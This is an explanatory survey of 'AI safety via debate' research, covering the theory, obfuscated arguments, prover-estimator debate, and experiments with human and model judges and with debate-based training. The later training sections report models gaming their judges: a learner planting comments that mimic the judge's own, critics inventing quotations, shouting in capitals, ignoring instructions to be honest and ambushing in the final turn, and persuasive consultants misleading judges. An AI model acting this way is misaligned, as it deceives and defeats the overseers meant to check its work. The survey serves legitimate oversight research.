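More accurate verdicts would probably help a learner, but the size of the benefit depends on whether the remaining errors are random or systematic. In DeepMind's study, the AI alone misjudged 12.3% of sentences, while the AI combined with assisted people misjudged 8.7%. To find out whether assisted people are worth including, researchers would have to compare a learner trained on the combined verdicts with one trained on the AI's verdicts alone, not just with one trained by unassisted people.

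## Debate between AI systems before a weaker judge

An AI helper can mislead a judge without the judge ever finding out. *Debate* adds an opponent that is rewarded for exposing the error. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, and both systems learn by playing it many times. After training, developers can skip the debates and use the answers directly.

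### Why lying should be harder

The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to defend every part of a false story because the opponent can expose it by refuting any one of them.

Suppose two systems debate where someone should go on holiday, one arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge now only has to decide whether the express service is that fast. Each debater has picked the point it considers decisive, so nobody has had to list every advantage of both places.

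Debate can reduce a large question to a small one. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers are below a million and how many of those are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too. The opponent says which half, the first debater splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and so on. After about 20 rounds, they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

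Irving and colleagues express this using complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. A judge who can only check a proposed answer quickly can handle the class of problems called NP. If both debaters play perfectly, the same judge can handle PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a modest amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. They call this an analogy, since real debaters and human judges make mistakes.

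"AI Safety via Debate" reports a small test with images of handwritten digits. A neural network that saw six random pixels of an image named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the six pixels shown to the same network, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The liar had to name its false digit at the start, and when it didn't have to commit to one, the honest debater's win rate fell to 74.4%. Neither debater could misreport a pixel, which made lying harder than it is in a debate conducted in words.

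### Arguments too tangled to refute

The opponent can refute a lie only by finding the flaw. In an *obfuscated argument*, both debaters know that a flaw exists but neither can find it. Beth Barnes described the problem in 2020, after it came up in experiments.

Her example is a very large number that is the product of two primes. A fast test shows that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. One of those ten claims is false, but the honest debater can only guess which, and loses if they challenge a true one.

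The original theory avoided this problem by assuming unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against an opponent with far more. But the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that people could check, so debate loses much of the brevity that made it attractive.

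*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the opponent's job instead. One system, the prover, splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. If the prover is right, it earns a reward that grows with the size of the estimator's error.

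In Barnes's example, the estimator knows that one of the ten ranges contains a factor, so it gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and gives the overall argument no credit. The prover cannot tell which claim is false either. Whichever claim it picks is probably true, so the estimator's error is only 10 percentage points and the prover gains little. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can, on average, limit any dishonest prover's gains in this way without needing vastly more computing power.

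The drawback is that some correct arguments lose. An honest prover is guaranteed to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims add up to only a small doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ measures how fragile the argument is. When two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A proof that fails if any of its 20 steps fails has a ρ of 20.

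For an argument with d levels of subclaims, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is:

1 / ρ^(d+1)

With three levels, that is 1/256 for the drug studies and 1/160,000 for the proof. Such a small reward could easily get lost in the noise of real training. Each extra subclaim per level also multiplies the bound on the estimator's work by at least eight, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. (The paper's July 2026 version also corrects an error in the main theorem, which came from the original definition of stability.)

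Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained small language models to play this game, and the models learned almost nothing. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's subclaims often had little to do with the claim they were meant to support. Guan and Hou do not think these results refute the theory. Their largest model had 8 billion parameters, and they never tested an obfuscated argument.

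### Experiments with human judges

In the first experiments, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) had people answer hard questions about long passages after reading arguments for two opposing answers. Neither one round of argument nor two made the judges significantly more accurate.

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the passage from the judges and let the debaters quote from it. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge can question a single expert who argues for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultants often misled judges by obscuring the relevant evidence. But the debaters were skilled people, and debates between copies of GPT-4 showed no such benefit.

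In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), human judges answered questions about a passage they could not read. They were right 88% of the time after a debate between AI systems, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor any arguments. Much of that gain must come from the debaters' quotations, since the judges had no other evidence from the passage. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. They became less accurate when a stronger consultant, a single AI arguing for one answer, advised them, because they agreed with it more often whether it was right or wrong.

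Rahman and colleagues (2025) tested debate on contested claims about subjects such as COVID-19, on which people already had opinions. People judged the claims up to 10 percentage points more accurately with debate than with consultancy. Debate helped people with mainstream beliefs more than it helped sceptics, who also became somewhat more accurate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran the largest recent test, with 507 people across five experiments. The questions concerned unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and neither had a hidden text to quote from. Judges' accuracy rose significantly after a debate, from 41.3% to 57.6%, but consultancy barely changed it (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

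These figures show that debate can move people away from false beliefs, but they are weak evidence that people can then tell which debater is right. The debate group started below the 50% that guessing would achieve, so tossing a coin would also have improved their accuracy. The percentages imply that 53 of 92 people were right after the debate, which is not significantly more than half.

Combining several judges helped. When Carro and colleagues weighted the judges' votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting the judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve the results further.

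### Experiments with model judges

Researchers can run far more debates if a weak AI model does the judging. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weak AI judges for debates about mathematics, coding, logic and images, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy than in the hidden-passage experiments, and judges did not consistently do better with debate than when they answered the question alone.

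Carro and colleagues also found mixed results with model judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, perhaps because it could not follow the arguments.

In *Scaling laws for scalable oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how often oversight succeeds as the gap in skill between the overseer and a stronger system widens. They rated both on the Elo scale used for chess players, in four kinds of contest. At a gap of 400 points, where the stronger chess player would expect to score about 91%, they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time. This was the highest rate of the four, and the next highest was 13.5%. The rates fell further as the systems became stronger. Debate may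 therefore slow the decline in a judge's reliability without stopping it.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the judge can see. If the judge can't see a passage, a debater can win just by quoting the sentence that settles the question. Someone overseeing a very capable system may have all the relevant documents and still not understand them, so experiments that show the judge everything are often more realistic.

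Results also depend on whether the debaters choose their sides. Irving and colleagues wanted them to be free to choose, and even to agree with each other, so that no system would have to practise deception. Many experiments assign one debater to the wrong answer. This guarantees a disagreement, but a model trained to be truthful may argue poorly for a false answer, which would make debate look better than it is.

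Assigning sides also makes consultancy a weak baseline for debate. If the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time, a judge who always believes it will be right 50% of the time. In *open consultancy*, the consultant argues for the answer it believes. If it is right 75% of the time, a judge who always believes it will also be right 75% of the time, which is a much higher baseline for debate to beat.

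Recchia and colleagues used the harder comparison in their study of people questioning a chatbot about specialist subjects. Half the participants first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers, which is similar to a one-round debate. This made them more accurate when the AI's own answer was wrong, but not overall. Presumably the extra argument also led some people to reject right answers.

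### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate that avoids several of these problems. A *proposer* writes a solution and argues for it. A *critic* then chooses whether to agree, and the judge, which can see the whole problem, decides whether the solution is correct. They compared this with open consultancy, which has the same proposer but no critic. In each of their five pairings, the debaters were copies of one model and the judge was a weaker model, usually from the same family.

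They scored judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. If 60.8% of answers are right, a judge who approves everything would be 60.8% accurate but score only 37.8 out of 100. In June 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal) added three pairings on mathematics. The table gives the scores for all eight pairings.

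| Debaters and judge | Task | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and one critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 71.9 | 76.6 | 89.6 | 90.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 62.1 | 61.5 | 76.1 | 77.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 66.1 | 69.2 | 84.6 | 83.3 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 78.9 | 77.7 | 77.3 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 72.9 | 74.1 | 75.2 | 73.9 |
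| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Maths | 64.1 | 53.5 | 70.9 | 69.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Maths | 75.0 | 68.2 | 72.7 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Maths | 62.5 | 54.1 | 62.5 | 57.5 |

On code and puzzles, debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for three pairings and made no difference for the other two. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before.

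Adding a second consultant that argued for its own answer did not close the gap on code, so the benefit did not come just from giving the judge more to read. In the successful pairings on code and puzzles, one critique produced nearly all of the gain, and rebuttals made no difference.

These results are the basis for the two conditions mentioned earlier: the critic must classify solutions better than the judge does, and the judge must check what the critic says. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once the critic had spoken. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had worked through the problem itself in 82% with consultancy but 31% with debate. The successful judges did so at least 91% of the time in full debates.

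These conditions are plausible, but five pairings are too few to establish them. Ranking the five pairings by a model trait unrelated to debate would still put the two failures at the bottom one time in ten, and the researchers examined several traits. The same two pairings also failed to meet both conditions, so the data cannot show whether one matters more. The strongest models worked on the puzzles, so their general ability could explain part of the pattern.

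In mathematics, the benefit of debate depended on what it was compared with. Debate significantly improved the accuracy of the judge, gpt-oss-20B, over consultancy, but the judge did just as well when it saw only the solution. The consultant's speeches had misled the judge, and debate only brought its accuracy back to what it was without them.

A commenter on the June post objected that macro-F1 can rise simply because a judge approves fewer answers. Elasky and colleagues replied that plain accuracy had risen by 7.6 to 10.9 percentage points in the three successful pairings on code and puzzles. The commenter also doubted that this was debate, since a critic that is free to agree is more like a grader's assistant than an opponent.

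More seriously, Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judges mostly accepted the critic's opinion, even though the prompt told them to check it. The June post reports that the larger Qwen pairing's judge had a recall (roughly, the share of answers it classified correctly) of 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that difference arises because critics make mistakes on harder problems. But if the judges did mostly defer to the critic, a developer could get similar verdicts by asking the critic directly. The judge adds protection only if it can overrule a critic that is mistaken or dishonest. Every judge in these experiments was a model, so the results don't show how often a person would do that.

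### Persuasion and truth

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems out-persuaded debate champions and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. If a system this persuasive argued for a wrong answer, many judges would probably believe it.

This is a stronger argument against consultancy than against debate, because in debate an equally skilled opponent answers the false argument. Suppose the true side's argument has persuasive strength t and the false side's has strength f. In the Bradley-Terry model, the judge's chance of picking the truth depends only on t − f. If better debaters raise t and f by the same amount, the judge is as accurate as before. Debate works if skill raises t more than f, and fails if the reverse is true. Comparisons of AI and human persuaders don't show which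 is the case, because they measure how strong an argument is, not whether being true makes it stronger.

Khan's result suggests that when debaters can quote a passage hidden from the judge, more skilful debating helps the judge find the truth. Without such quotations, the judge's existing beliefs may matter more. Irving and colleagues worried that no reply would succeed if a debater opened with a falsehood the judge already believed. Carro and colleagues tested a similar case by instructing model judges to hold false beliefs. Reading a debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13.1% to 8.1% but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 3.5% to 20.2%.

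### Training on the verdicts

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method, so the most relevant experiments are those that train a model on the judge's verdicts. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that judges became 4 percentage points more accurate after the debaters were trained to win. Judges did not improve in the same way when consultants were trained to be convincing. This is good evidence that training models to debate favoured the truth on their task, but they measured the judge's verdicts, not whether a learner gave better answers.

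In *RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve competition mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a much weaker Llama model as judge. The Qwen model's solutions became more accurate than those of a model trained with consultancy, but less accurate than those of a model trained on the correct answers.

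Meanwhile the judge got worse, increasingly rejecting correct solutions as the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language. In one version the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The proposer may have kept improving because only the difference in reward between correct and wrong solutions matters. If the judge accepts 10% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution is still twice as likely to be accepted. Wells and colleagues show a single training run for each method, and they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for consultancy.

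The strongest evidence comes from Google DeepMind. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems, with the weaker Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The proposer's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the remaining share.

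Without a critic, the learner soon began exploiting the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that were written to look like the judge's own. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. With a critic, accuracy rose more slowly but levelled off instead of falling. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A model trained on the correct answers peaked at 77.3%, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between that model and the one trained without a critic.

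The difference between the peaks is small, and it is less certain than the statistics imply because several attempts at the same problem were counted as independent. The levelling off matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

In one of these experiments, letting the proposer rebut the critic kept the verdicts more accurate for longer, but only when the researchers weakened the judge by making it answer briefly and without prior reasoning. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) also reports mixed results for rebuttals. It used a substitute for training that takes less compute, in which a model writes many solutions and keeps the one that does best with the judge. Rebuttals improved accuracy on code and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs. Adding a critic generally helped, but choosing the most effective critiques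 brought no measurable further gain. The main test covered only 28 questions, so it could easily have missed a small gain.

Training did not make DeepMind's critics honest. The researchers had told some of them to confirm correct solutions, but the reward for winning soon overrode that instruction. Facing the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the experiment, that this is acceptable in principle because developers discard the critic after training, and a solution that survives unfair attacks is more likely to be sound. But they add that the critic's tricks do "not necessarily inspire confidence."

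When critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every debate by overwhelming the judge, and the learner's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words. That is enough to point out a wrong sum, but it may be too little to explain a subtle error to a judge who barely understands the subject. As learners improve, a larger share of their errors will presumably be subtle.
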